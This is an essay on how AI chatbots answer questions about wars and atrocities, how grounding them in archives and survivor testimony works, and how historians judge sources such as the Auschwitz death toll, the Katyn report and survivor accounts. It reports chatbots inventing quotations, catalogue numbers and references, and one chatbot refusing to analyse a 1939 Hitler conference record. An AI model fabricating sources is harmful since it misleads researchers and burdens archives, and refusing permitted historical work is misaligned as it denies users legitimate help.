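# Archives and survivor testimony as sources for what AI models say about history

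## How chatbots answer questions about history, and what archives could add

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on large language models, about wars, atrocities and disputed events. Many of the answers are right, but others contain fabrications, which are statements, quotations or references that the model made up. One remedy is to have the model search a collection held by an archive, museum or library, such as state records or interviews with survivors, and answer from what it finds. This is a form of grounding, which means making a model base its answer on identified sources it receives with the question rather than on what it learned in training.

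Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, encountered several kinds of failure when she used ChatGPT to look for the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. The date matters because the annexation of Austria, the Evian Conference on refugees and the November pogrom all happened that year, and historians read the book differently depending on where it comes in the sequence. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) recounts that ChatGPT first named the book's publisher, Julius Streicher, as its author instead of Ernst Hiemer. After she corrected this, ChatGPT pointed her in the same session to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she checked and found to be real. In a later session, however, its answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another,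 it supplied a link to a supposed scholarly resource, which was actually a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring the publisher as a martyr.

Waddington caught all of this because she knew the material. She does not oppose the tools, which have led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she did not know existed. The Goebbels lead was also good, but ChatGPT withdrew it as confidently as it had given it, so a student would have had no way to tell which answer to believe.

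Archivists encounter the same failures when people request documents that do not exist. The *Important notice* published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in December 2025 warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents, and refer to platforms that have never existed. It adds that a reference nobody can find does not mean the ICRC is withholding information, which suggests that fabricated references can lead people to suspect an archive of hiding records. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

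Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that the library estimates ChatGPT generates 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions cite things that do not exist, but those take a lot of work to answer. A librarian can check a journal article against published indexes, but it is much harder to rule out a single letter, which might be in a box that nobody has listed. McQuirter (2026) reports in *AI for Archival Research?* that chatbots bring the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware researchers who had not noticed its collections before, but also tell them about items it does not hold.

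A 2025 survey gives some idea of how many people rely on chatbots for this kind of history. *The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports that 18.6% of respondents in the United States and 12.7% in Germany had used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust. Makhortykh, who studies AI and memory at the University of Bern, and Victoria Vziatysheva surveyed 1,000 people in each country. Makhortykh points out that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, gives the answer directly, so users have little reason to open any links that come with it.

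### Answering from training alone

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, and the process repeats. Training sets the model's internal numbers so that these probabilities fit the patterns in an enormous body of text. The model keeps no index of the documents it learned from and cannot reliably trace a sentence back to one of them. It therefore produces genuine and false archive references by the same process. Catalogue numbers have a regular format, and a model that has learned the format can fill it in whether or not a matching document exists.

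The choice usually involves some chance, and earlier turns of a conversation also shift the probabilities. This is probably part of why Waddington got a real diary entry in one session and a denial of it in another.

When many people have written about an event, a model's most likely continuation also tends to be correct. Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, a collection of essays by scholars and museum professionals, accept that models often give accurate accounts of well-documented events. Models are less reliable when an event is poorly documented. Makhortykh (2024), in *AI and the Holocaust*, a report commissioned by UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, gives examples from early chatbots. When asked about the 1941 massacres at Liubar in Ukraine, Google's Bard gave details from the much better known massacre at Babyn Yar, so it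 was wrong about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part. ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", which never happened, apparently by analogy with the "Holocaust by bullets", the usual name for the mass shootings. Bard also made up quotations from witnesses.

Bard no longer exists under that name, but newer chatbots show the same pattern. In 2026 Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, asked three chatbots what a schoolgirl he calls Setsuko S. had said in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1944. Her family had the diary printed privately in 2019, and it is not online. Setsuko spent the war in the Japanese countryside and never visited Saipan. Sand (2026) reports in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* that Gemini Pro described her as a typist working on the island and quoted as the diary's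 opening a line that came from an unidentified Japanese soldier. ChatGPT supplied several lines of false quotation. Sand argues that the question gave the chatbots little more than a Japanese woman's name, a diary and Saipan, and that nearly everything in English that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle.

The third chatbot, DeepSeek, answered that it knew of no verifiable sources on such a diary. Sand is wary of generalising from one question asked on one day, but the reply counts against the ICRC's statement that these tools "always produce an answer". Chatbots can abstain, although a model working from training alone has no good way to determine when it should.

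*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) notes that training data on contested events probably contains errors, material that promotes denial, and contradictory interpretations, especially across languages. Models tend to repeat whatever is most common in that data, so the same question can get a different account in Russian than in English.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

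Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to ground a model's answers in sources. Software searches a collection and passes the best-matching passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. For Sand's question, suppose an archive held Setsuko's diary in translation, the diary of a soldier who fought on Saipan, and the papers of a few hundred other people.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, because a whole diary covers too much to match well against one question. Setsuko's entry for 20 August 1944 might be one passage. Each passage should carry its metadata, the information that describes a record. Here that means the diarist, the date, the place of writing, the language and the edition. A second model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents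 its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a readable meaning by itself. A simplified embedding could have just two, the first standing for the fighting on Saipan and the second for a schoolgirl's life at home. Setsuko's entry about the island might then be (0.6, 0.8), the soldier's account of hiding in a cave (1, 0), and Setsuko's entry about a shift in the aeroplane factory (0, 1).

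When the question arrives, the same model converts it too, say to (0.8, 0.6). The search then scores each passage by how nearly its list points in the same direction as the question's. All the lists in this example have length 1, so the score is simply the sum of the products:

- Setsuko on Saipan: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- the soldier in the cave: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- Setsuko at the factory: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

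The software takes the top few passages, perhaps two here, and places them in the model's input with the question and an instruction to answer only from these passages, cite them, and say so if they do not contain the answer. The model then writes token by token as before, but the diary's words are now part of the text it is continuing and strongly influence its predictions. A good answer would be that Setsuko read a newspaper report on the deaths of Japanese civilians on Saipan and resolved to be "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice". Each passage has a label, which the program turns into a link so that the reader can open the entry and check the answer.

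If the collection did not include Setsuko's diary, the search would still return the highest-scoring passage, which in this example is the one from the soldier in his cave. The system should then abstain by telling the user that the collection does not answer the question. For that to happen, either the software must reject low scores (and 0.80 may not look low) or the model must detect that the passage is not Setsuko's. If both fail, the user gets a soldier's words under a schoolgirl's name, much as Sand did, but with a citation. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also makes a moral case for abstention, arguing that gaps in testimony are "facts to honor" and that AI should admit the limits of the record.

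The procedure does not force a model to stay within the passages it is given, and some of Waddington's other tests show how it can fail even when it has the text. Waddington gave Gemini a passage from *Mein Kampf* for source analysis. Gemini attributed it to the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and built a plausible context around the mistake. Metadata attached to the passage would probably have prevented that. It would not have helped when she uploaded the record of a conference that Hitler held with his commanders in November 1939. The chatbot identified the title and date, then stopped and responded that it could not process the document. That looks like a safety restriction, which better search would not remove.

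Many chatbots already retrieve pages from the open web before they answer, but the web is a poor collection for this purpose. In searches for "Holocaust" in Cyrillic script in 2020 and 2021, between 8 and 14 percent of the top ten results on Yandex and Bing promoted denial, according to Makhortykh's UNESCO report. An archive adds selection and description. A library may well hold the neo-Nazi edition of *Der Giftpilz* that ChatGPT recommended to Waddington, but its catalogue would identify it as neo-Nazi.

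Zekher, a small open-source project, does not split its texts into passages. Its model uses search tools to query the sources itself, taking facts from the Holocaust Lexicon of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre. It then offers audio clips from interviews that the psychologist David Boder recorded with survivors in 1946. The model's instructions require it to say when the Lexicon lacks something and forbid it to summarise testimony. An earlier version answered from the testimony, but the developers changed this to avoid giving outdated information or misrepresenting survivors.

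### What the collections contain

Zekher's developers treat a lexicon and an interview differently because they were produced in different ways. Archival material in general should also be treated according to how it was produced.

Officials wrote state and perpetrator records at the time of the events, for their own purposes. The Arolsen Archives in Germany, the largest archive on the victims and survivors of Nazi persecution, hold over 30 million pages with information on about 17.5 million people, according to Lee and colleagues. They include prisoner and transfer lists, which can establish that a camp office registered a person on a given day but contain almost nothing about what happened to that person between entries. Humanitarian organisations also left records from the same wars. The ICRC's archives for 1863 to 1975 are open to the public.

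Testimony is a witness's or survivor's own account, usually given in an interview long after the events, though Boder's recordings are an early exception. Yad Vashem has tens of thousands of testimonies, and its staff use software to find the names of murdered people whom survivors mentioned in passing. Lee and colleagues estimate that institutions together hold hundreds of thousands of hours of audiovisual testimony, more than any one person could listen to.

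Museum databases hold structured entries on people, objects or places. In November 2025 Yad Vashem's count of identified Holocaust victims passed five million names, according to a Reuters report in CTech, and the centre expected machine learning to uncover perhaps 250,000 more. Database entries are easy for a machine to process because every fact has its own field, but each entry summarises documents and testimony that may have disagreed.

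Historians also write and edit reference works, such as Yad Vashem's Lexicon and the online Holocaust Encyclopedia of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. These works give conclusions in plain prose, which makes them the easiest material for a chatbot to answer from. Lee and colleagues report that visits to the Encyclopedia through ChatGPT rose dramatically in the first nine months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The museum cannot tell how many other people saw the link but didn't click it because the chatbot's summary was enough for them.

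Each of these collections has a custodian, the institution that holds it and decides who may use it and how. Custodians also document provenance, which is where a record came from and who has held it. Their holdings are incomplete and mostly not online. Lee and colleagues report that major international libraries typically have less than 10% of their collections online.

### Supported claims and true claims

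A citation lets a reader check whether the source makes the claim attributed to it. Even if it does, the source may be wrong.

Setsuko's entry shows how easily this happens. According to Sand, the American journalist Robert Sherrod first reported the mass suicides on Saipan, in sensational terms. Japanese newspapers exaggerated the story, Setsuko read it in her paper, and she dramatised it further in a diary that she kept as homework for a teacher. "Setsuko wrote that the Japanese on Saipan had shaken the world" is supported and true. Without "Setsuko wrote that", the claim is still supported by a real page, but the system is now stating wartime propaganda as fact. *Der Giftpilz* is a harsher case, because every antisemitic claim in it would count as supported if a system cited the book, and an archive's copy is authentic.

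A grounded answer has to keep track of who is speaking and reflect how settled the question is. Denied history is history that evidence has settled but that people attack for political reasons. Makhortykh's UNESCO report defines Holocaust denial as any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not take place, and distortion as an intentional effort to excuse or minimise it, for instance by lowering the number of victims. Disputed history is history on which informed scholars disagree. For example, historians agree that the Nazi leadership set out to murder the Jews of Europe but disagree about when it made the decision.

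A system should answer a question about the gas chambers with the facts and the evidence for them, and a question about the timing of the decision with the competing views and who holds them. Search alone does not make this distinction. Embeddings capture what a text is about, so a denier's pamphlet and a court's findings on the same gas chamber may score almost the same. Many questions are harder to classify than these. Makhortykh and colleagues observe that scholars often have no consensus on lesser-known atrocities, but politicians exploit these events anyway. A historian then has to judge which parts of the dispute are scholarship.

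### The case for archives

Makhortykh's 2024 UNESCO report was an early statement of the concern. Besides fabrication, it covered fake historical evidence, manipulation of chatbots by extremists, the spread of denial through biased data, and the reduction of a vast history to its best-known episodes. It advised archives, museums and memorials to keep digitising and to draw up guidelines on what information AI systems should use when they retrieve and generate answers, with attention to copyright and victims' privacy. Two years later, Makhortykh argues that institutions that protect the integrity of historical knowledge matter more than ever, because anyone can now produce convincing fake documents.

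Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs the Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex, argues in *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* that experts should help provide and tag data for public AI systems, such as the chatbots people already use, and help supervise them. She adds that policymakers may have to force the companies to let experts take part. In Computer Weekly's *Researchers say AI fails to describe complexities of Holocaust*, she says that "good data comes from the Holocaust organisation", provided the organisation first digitises its holdings strategically, with correct and standardised metadata.

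Around 2000, early search engines returned denial sites to people who asked whether the Holocaust had really happened. Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman, writing in Lee and colleagues, recall that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum responded by expanding its online reference material and working with Google to improve its ranking. They ask whether something similar could work for language models. The precedent is encouraging up to a point, but a chatbot rewrites the museum's page instead of sending the reader to it, as a search engine did. The museum therefore loses control over the wording unless it runs the chatbot itself or has an agreement with the company that does.

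Some of the advocates' own observations count against their case. Makhortykh's UNESCO report warns that when technology companies correct errors by filtering for a few authoritative sources, they may narrow public understanding to what those sources cover. Richardson-Walden has found that most Holocaust organisations, especially in Europe, have neither the digital staff nor the money to build and maintain AI systems. She told Computer Weekly that very few have a clear digitisation strategy, and that the organisations instead digitise testimonies and other material when a particular exhibition needs them.

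## Deciding what a document or a testimony can prove

Even if an archive put its whole collection online, it would not be vouching for what its documents and witnesses say. The USC Shoah Foundation at the University of Southern California holds one of the largest collections of filmed interviews with Holocaust survivors. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) state that the foundation "does not verify the accuracy of the information in the videotaped interviews" and describe the interviewees' statements as personal opinion and lived experience.

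The disclaimer is partly legal protection, but it also describes how archives normally work. An archive can promise that a recording is genuine and that its origin is known. To certify the content, staff would have to investigate every name, date and place in interviews that each cover a whole life. Correcting the content would be worse, because a mistake can also be evidence, for instance of a rumour that spread through a camp. A witness who gets a date wrong may also be the only person who described a particular killing. Archives therefore keep the account as the witness gave it and leave users to judge it.

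Until now, a historian, or a reader with a historian's book, has usually decided what a document or testimony can prove. A chatbot that answers from an archive's collection takes over that role. Unless someone has assessed the sources before the software indexes them, the model receives a passage with a date and a respected institution's name, but no information about how reliable the passage is.

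### Source criticism

Historians use source criticism to decide what a document or testimony can prove. They ask who made it, when, for whom, and what that person could have known, then look for other evidence that confirms or contradicts it. A clerk who typed a transfer list in a concentration camp had to account for the prisoners on it and had little reason to invent them, so the list is strong evidence of who was on a transport and on what day. But the clerk may not have known why the SS chose those people. Setsuko never saw Saipan, so she is a poor source on the battle, but she is a good source on what a Japanese schoolgirl read and wrote about it.

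Sources confirm each other only if they are independent. Many survivors have said that the Nazis made soap from human fat. In The Forward's *What the Survivor and Historian Know*, a former project director of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum writes that historians find at best insufficient evidence for this. The director refused to display a cake of soap, as did colleagues at Yad Vashem and at the Auschwitz and Majdanek museums. The witnesses may have been sincere, but if a thousand prisoners heard the same rumour, their statements confirm only that it was common.

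Retrieval adds to this problem because it selects passages that resemble the question. A user who asks about the soap will get testimony from the witnesses who mentioned it, and none from the many who had nothing to report.

If a model will search a collection, somebody has to write these judgements into the metadata before indexing, because the model can use only what arrives with the passage. Nobody could do this page by page for the 30 million pages in the Arolsen Archives, but the judgements are mostly the same for records that one office produced for one purpose. A historian can therefore assess a whole series of transfer lists at once, and assess individually only the items that are known to be wrong or that users are likely to ask about. Each judgement also has to specify which kinds of claim it covers, because the single label "reliable" will mislead someone who relies on a document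 for a claim it can't support.

### The Auschwitz death toll

Most early estimates of the number of people killed at Auschwitz are far too high. Franciszek Piper, who directed historical research at the Auschwitz museum, explains in *How Many People Died in Auschwitz?* (2003) that Soviet troops found no German documents there in January 1945 from which anyone could calculate the toll. The transport lists and the reports on selections no longer existed. Survivors and some SS men believed that millions had died there.

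The Soviet investigators concluded that the prisoners did not know the total number of victims, so they tried to calculate it from the capacity of the crematoria. Piotr Setkiewicz, head of research at the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, explains the calculation in the museum's *The research on the number of victims of the camp*. The investigators multiplied the number of bodies each crematorium could burn by the time it had been in operation, which gave 5.2 million. They reduced this to four million to allow for breakdowns and for periods when no transports came. But they took the capacity from survivors, who put it at about 3,000 bodies a day for one of the larger crematoria, while a report by the camp's construction office put it at 1,440. They also made a large error in the opposite direction by leaving out the bodies that the SS burned in the open, perhaps 40 percent of the total.

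Rudolf Höss, the camp's commandant, gave conflicting figures for the death toll. At Nuremberg he testified that it was at least 2.5 million, according to the museum's online reply to deniers who point to the changing toll. A year later, in a memoir he wrote in a Polish prison, he called that number "much too high". He wrote that he had never known the total but could remember the figures for the major deportations, which ranged from 20,000 people from Belgium to 400,000 from Hungary. The eight figures he listed add up to 1.13 million. That is close to the truth, but nobody could have known this from Höss alone, since a man awaiting trial for mass murder has an obvious reason to lower the number.

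Better estimates of the Auschwitz death toll came from deportation records, which historians could use only as archives in different countries opened. Raul Hilberg, an American historian, arrived at about one million Jewish victims in the early 1960s. In Poland, communist censorship prevented challenges to the figure of four million until 1990, when Piper was able to publish his research.

Piper worked country by country. He had transport lists for France and the Netherlands. Railway tickets from the deportations survive for Greece, and reports by the German embassy and the head of the Hungarian gendarmerie survive for Hungary. No transport lists survive for most Polish Jews, so historians work from how many people disappeared from each ghetto's records. Setkiewicz gives the example of the ghettos in the Zagłębie region, which lost around 30,000 people to Auschwitz between mid-May and August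 1942.

This gave about 1.3 million people deported to the camp. The SS issued slightly over 400,000 prisoner numbers, and almost everyone who did not receive one was killed on arrival. To find how many registered prisoners died, historians subtract those whom the SS released or transferred to other camps, those who escaped, and those whom the Soviet army liberated. In round figures:

- killed on arrival: 1.3 million deported − 0.4 million registered = 0.9 million
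- total killed: 0.9 million + about 0.2 million registered prisoners = 1.1 million

The museum's table of victims, *Overall numbers by ethnicity or category of deportee*, takes its figures from Piper: one million Jews, 70,000 to 75,000 Poles, 21,000 Roma and Sinti, 15,000 Soviet prisoners of war and 10,000 to 15,000 others. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum gives the same total and almost the same breakdown.

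Suppose a collection holds the Soviet report, both of Höss's statements and Piper's study, and a system gives them equal weight. Asked how many people died at Auschwitz, it would probably answer that estimates range from 1.1 million to four million. Each number would have a genuine citation, but the answer would be wrong because it presents a settled question as open. No serious historian now defends four million, though specialists still differ a little. Piper himself, in *Estimating the Number of Deportees to and Victims of the Auschwitz-Birkenau Camp*, put the upper limit of recent research at one and a half million.

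Deniers use the same contrast. They argue that if the number could change so much, the sources behind it must be worthless. They also argue that a fall of nearly three million at Auschwitz should reduce the total for the Holocaust by as much. But Western historians such as Hilberg had worked independently of the Soviet figure, so there was nothing to subtract when Poland abandoned it. A chatbot that offers a range from 1.1 to four million gives deniers their premise and leaves out the explanation. There are also people who want a higher number. Setkiewicz describes some who compare the Polish censuses of 1939 and 1946, find about eleven million people missing, and assume that many of them must have died at Auschwitz. (Poland's borders had moved in the meantime.)

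Simple rules for choosing among the sources do not help much. A reader who prefers the official record, or the one closest to the events, would choose the Soviet report. A reader who prefers the most common figure would probably choose it too, since newspapers and textbooks repeated its figure for decades. A reader who prefers the word of the person in charge would choose Höss. Choosing the newest study can also fail. In 2002 Fritjof Meyer, a journalist at *Der Spiegel*, put the toll at about 510,000 in the scholarly journal *Osteuropa* and presented his findings as the result of newly discovered documents. Piper wrote a critical review partly because the journal was so prestigious.

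An approach that works is to rank the sources by scholarly status, meaning how well their methods have held up when other specialists examined them. Piper's study then comes first for the number of dead. The Soviet report is labeled as a superseded estimate, with an explanation of why it was wrong, and Höss's statements are labeled as a perpetrator's contradictory testimony. The software can pass the model only the top-ranked source or all of them with their labels. If a user asks why an old textbook gives the number as four million, the order changes, and the system should cite the Soviet report.

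Deciding what a source can prove takes continuing human judgement, and a rule of trusting the museum is not enough. Before 1990 the Auschwitz museum was not free to publish the right total, and its present website also needs some care. The written page gives the figure in Höss's Nuremberg testimony as 2.5 million, while Setkiewicz, in the podcast transcript, gives it as almost four million. A historian would settle the difference from the trial record. The word "million" is also missing from the written page's sentence on Piper's result, which reads "approximately 1.3 people were deported to Auschwitz". An AI system that quoted this sentence exactly would be making a claim that is supported by its source but false.

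### An official report that lies

The Soviet figure for Auschwitz was a poor estimate of a real German crime, but the state commission responsible for investigating German crimes also endorsed a fabrication. In April and May 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners, including more than 4,000 in the Katyn Forest near Smolensk. The Germans announced in April 1943 that they had found the graves. After the Red Army recaptured the area, a special commission under Nikolai Burdenko, a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reported in January 1944 that the Germans had shot the prisoners in the autumn of 1941.

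The Soviet Special Commission's report (1944) is impressive by the usual signs of quality. It lists forensic experts with their posts and titles, gives exact locations, and includes statements by named farmers, priests, engineers and a doctor. Women who worked at a country house used by a German unit recalled trucks, single shots at regular intervals and blood on a soldier's cuff. A schoolteacher said she had hidden an escaped Polish officer in her attic in 1941, and produced a book in which she had written his name. His name was also on the German list of men shot in 1940, so her story appeared to prove the list false.

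In *The Katyn Lie* (2020), the Polish historian Witold Wasilewski uses documents from Russian archives to show how the authorities produced this evidence. Between October 1943 and January 1944, before the commission met, security officers opened the graves and planted papers dated later than the spring of 1940. They questioned nearly a hundred people, many of whom they could threaten with charges of collaborating with the Germans. One important witness, Parfion Kiselov, withdrew his statement to the Germans and repeated the Soviet version in front of foreign journalists. The commission then spent about ten days interviewing people the officers had already prepared. Its official name included the phrase "by the German fascist invaders", so the verdict was decided before the first meeting.

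A historian who asked the standard questions would have had doubts even without those archives. The organisation that supplied the evidence was one of the two suspects, and the intended audience was foreign. The commission cited more than a hundred witnesses, but all of them had been under the control of the same police, so their testimony was closer to one source than to a hundred. At the press conference, Richard Lauterbach of *Time* asked why men shot in August or September were wearing such warm clothes. Wasilewski thinks his question may be why later Soviet documents date the shootings only to "autumn".

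The stronger evidence comes from papers that the Soviet leadership never meant to publish. The European Court of Human Rights' *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013) reproduces the Politburo's order of 5 March 1940 and a secret note of 1959 from Aleksandr Shelepin, the head of the KGB, to Nikita Khrushchev. Shelepin reported that the NKVD had shot 21,857 people, 4,421 of them in the Katyn Forest, and proposed destroying their files in case the truth came out. He had no reason to invent his own service's guilt in a secret note to his superior. His figure for Katyn is also close to the 4,243 bodies that an international team organised by the Germans exhumed in 1943, whereas Burdenko's experts had reported 11,000.

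The German investigation shows why motive alone is not enough to judge a source. Joseph Goebbels publicised it to divide the Allies, but it was right about who had killed the Polish officers. A rule that excluded propaganda would have excluded it.

Soviet prosecutors submitted Burdenko's report at Nuremberg as exhibit USSR-54. A catalogue entry that described it only as a Nuremberg exhibit would be accurate but badly misleading, because the exhibit number just shows that the prosecutors offered it to the court. The judges did not mention Katyn in their judgment. An online edition of the report begins with a note that the Soviets had committed the crime. But if software splits the text into passages, the note stays with the first one, and the statement about blood on the soldier's cuff reaches the model without any warning. The note needs to accompany every passage. Removing the report would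 be a mistake, since it is the best evidence of what the Soviet government wanted people to believe.

The Soviet Union admitted responsibility for the Katyn massacre in 1990, and the Russian parliament confirmed in 2010 that Stalin had given the order. In April 2026, however, the Russian Military Historical Society, a state body, opened an exhibition beside the Katyn cemetery. *Russia installs exhibition on Polish Russophobia outside Katyn cemetery* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports that the society describes the exhibition as presenting evidence of "a German trace" in the killings. In *Moscow sparks outrage with 'Polish Russophobia' show at Katyn massacre site* (Lezon, 2026), a spokesman for Poland's Institute of National Remembrance says Russia is returning to the 1943 version of events. This denial comes from the kind of institution that an AI system might otherwise treat as authoritative.

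### The four chimneys

A truthful witness can also be wrong. The psychoanalyst Dori Laub described an interview at Yale with a woman in her late sixties who had seen the prisoners' uprising at Auschwitz in October 1944. Thomas Trezise's *Witnessing Witnessing* (2013) quotes his account. The woman spoke almost in a whisper until she came to the revolt, then suddenly became intense and said, "we saw four chimneys going up in flames, exploding."

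Historians objected that the prisoners had blown up only one chimney. They argued that because the survivor's memory was fallible, nobody could rely on her account, and deniers would use any error to discredit everything else. Laub replied that the survivor was testifying to something more important than the number of chimneys, "the reality of an unimaginable occurrence".

The historians were right about the number, and the Auschwitz death toll shows that their fear of deniers was reasonable. But her mistake doesn't make the rest of her account worthless. She had no reason to count chimneys during an explosion. There is other evidence that the revolt took place, and only someone who was there can report what it was like to watch.

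Laub's position also has a difficulty, because Laub himself decided what the witness was really testifying to. Trezise's article *Between History and Psychoanalysis* (2008) treats the case as a conflict between two ways of receiving testimony and examines the problem of selective listening. Laub replied in *On Holocaust Testimony and Its "Reception" within Its Own Frame* (2009), where he defended an approach closely informed by psychoanalysis.

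The woman's words are much better known from Laub's essay than from any recording, so an AI model could easily present Laub's interpretation as her own statement. A careful system would use her testimony for what she saw and felt, take the number of chimneys from research on the revolt, and attribute the interpretation to Laub. It would also direct readers to a recording where possible. The Fortunoff Video Archive's page on Trezise, for example, links his book to the three testimonies it cites.

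### Comparing many witnesses

A single testimony can be hard to judge. Christopher Browning, an American historian of the Holocaust, worked out how to use many testimonies when there is almost no other evidence. He did so after reading the judgment in the trial of Walther Becker, the German police chief in the Polish town of Starachowice. In October 1942 Becker helped clear the nearby ghetto, from which the Germans sent nearly 4,000 Jews to the Treblinka death camp. A Hamburg court acquitted him in 1972. According to History News Network's *How Christopher Browning realized the importance of eyewitness testimony*, the judge dismissed some 100 survivors' statements on the principle that eyewitness testimony was "the most unreliable form of evidence".

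For *Remembering Survival* (2010), Browning collected statements by 292 survivors of the ghetto and the town's slave labour camps. Some dated from just after the war, and others from German investigations of the 1960s or video projects of later decades. He also interviewed survivors himself. *Ordinary Memory*, in the Jewish Review of Books, describes his standard as "accuracy, and not just sincerity". He compared what survivors said about the same events and drew his firmest conclusions where different accounts agreed.

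What a testimony can prove depends partly on when the person spoke and to whom. Browning explained this in a 2018 lecture, which the USC Shoah Foundation's *Christopher Browning Talks About the Changing Attitudes of Witness Testimony in Genocide Studies* summarises. The earliest accounts are fresh and detailed. Those from the 1960s concentrate on evidence that would convict someone, and those from the 1970s are often not in chronological order. After 1994, the Shoah Foundation's interviewers followed a standard plan covering the person's whole life. One survivor hardly mentioned Starachowice until the interviewer pressed, and then talked about it for 40 minutes. Many women did not speak about sexual assault in the camps for decades, so the absence of assault from an early statement does not show that none happened.

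Late testimony can be contaminated, because witnesses read books and hear each other's stories. Browning looked for this contamination, but he also found that witnesses had mostly given very similar accounts over the years. This counts against the view that late testimony mainly reflects the time when it is given.

The method has limits that matter for automating it. It needs many survivors, and Starachowice had unusually many because a large number of Jews there had bribed their way into labour camps. Browning also admitted that he often relied on trained intuition to decide when to follow a witness, which is hard to turn into a rule for software. The Jewish Review of Books complains that he broke the testimonies into separate facts, which made the survivors hard to tell apart.

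A system that retrieves the five best-matching passages from 292 interviews does not make the full comparison that Browning made. The five may come from people who knew one another or had read the same book, and the search will miss a witness who described the event in different words, so agreement among the five is weak evidence. Where a historian has already made the full comparison, it is safer to take the facts from the historian's work and use the interviews for people's own accounts of what happened to them.

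### Matching claims to sources

A historian's synthesis should therefore outrank a primary source when the answer depends on combining many records, as a death toll does, or when whoever made the record lacked knowledge or had a reason to lie. It should not outrank a witness on what that witness went through, or the text of an order on what was ordered. But historians in the Eastern Bloc worked under censorship for decades and repeated Burdenko's conclusions, and a system that preferred their books to a smuggled testimony would have been wrong. A synthesis should rank higher when its author could see the evidence and publish freely, and when other specialists have checked the result.

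The table applies this to the kinds of claim that users most often ask about.

| Type of claim | Sources that can carry it | Sources to treat with caution | When a historian's synthesis comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Lists by people who did the counting; for totals, research that combines many lists, such as Piper's | Estimates by witnesses, perpetrators or investigators who had no documents | For almost any total. The list itself comes first for the number of names on it. |
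| Date | Routine records from the time, such as transfer lists and dated orders | Dates recalled years later; papers that someone had a reason to forge, as at Katyn | When records conflict or may be false, or when the event was a gradual process |
| Responsibility | Orders and secret internal reports, checked against physical evidence and testimony | Public statements by a suspect or an accused government | Usually, with the order shown beside it if one survives |
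| Experience | Testimony, diaries and letters by the person concerned | Other people's summaries of what the person said | Only for how common an experience was, never for what one person went through |
| Meaning | The witness, for what an event meant to them; a named scholar, for a wider interpretation | An interpretation with no name attached, or one credited to the witness by mistake | No fixed order: the system should name whoever holds the view |

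## Finding out what a collection leaves out

A system can answer only from what somebody recorded, kept and put online, so judging those sources well doesn't make up for the ones that are missing. Its answers read just as smoothly when most of the people concerned never gave an account. Before a custodian lets a model answer from a collection, someone therefore has to find out whom and what the collection leaves out, and why.

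### Four moments at which silences enter

In *Silencing the Past* (2015, first published in 1995), the Haitian scholar Michel-Rolph Trouillot names four moments when silences enter history: when people make sources, when archives assemble them, when someone retrieves facts from them to tell a story, and when people decide what the story means. Most of his examples in the chapter "The Three Faces of Sans Souci" concern Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. In 1802 Sans Souci fought both the French army and the Black generals who had temporarily joined it. One of those generals, Henry Christophe, who later became king, had him killed at a meeting.

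Trouillot uses Caribbean plantation records to show how omissions arise in the making of sources. Planters and overseers often did not register the birth of a Black baby who seemed unlikely to live, and added it later if the child survived. They did this because it was a practical way to keep the accounts, not to hide births, which mattered a great deal to the supply of labour. A person or model counting births from these records will get too low a number.

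The papers of Donatien Rochambeau, the last commander of the French expedition, show how assembling an archive can leave an important figure almost unmentioned. They have more than fifty entries on Fressinet, a minor French general, eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. Yet Sans Souci had come close to upsetting the plans of both sides, and the French lost 400 men in a single day's offensive in September 1802. Software that ranked people by number of mentions would make Fressinet a leading figure of the war.

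Sans Souci's rank and his early part in the slave uprising had been in print since the late eighteenth century. Writers rarely used these facts, and most mentioned him without giving his rank or even his first name. They resurfaced only in the 1980s, when they were treated as a discovery.

The fourth moment concerns Christophe's favourite residence, a palace he named Sans Souci. Later writers tended to say the name came from Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam, but Trouillot finds the evidence for this thin. The German geographer Karl Ritter drew and described Christophe's palace eight days after the king's death without mentioning Potsdam. The explanation became accepted anyway, so the palace's name helped people forget Colonel Sans Souci when it could have reminded them of him.

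Trouillot warns that the four moments overlap and that they are tools for thinking, not a description of how any single history came about. They are useful because different silences need different remedies. Better search can recover the colonel's rank, but no software can recover records of the children who were never registered. Trouillot also doubts that adding more material is enough, since somebody still has to recognise that a neglected fact matters.

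### Who gave testimony, and when

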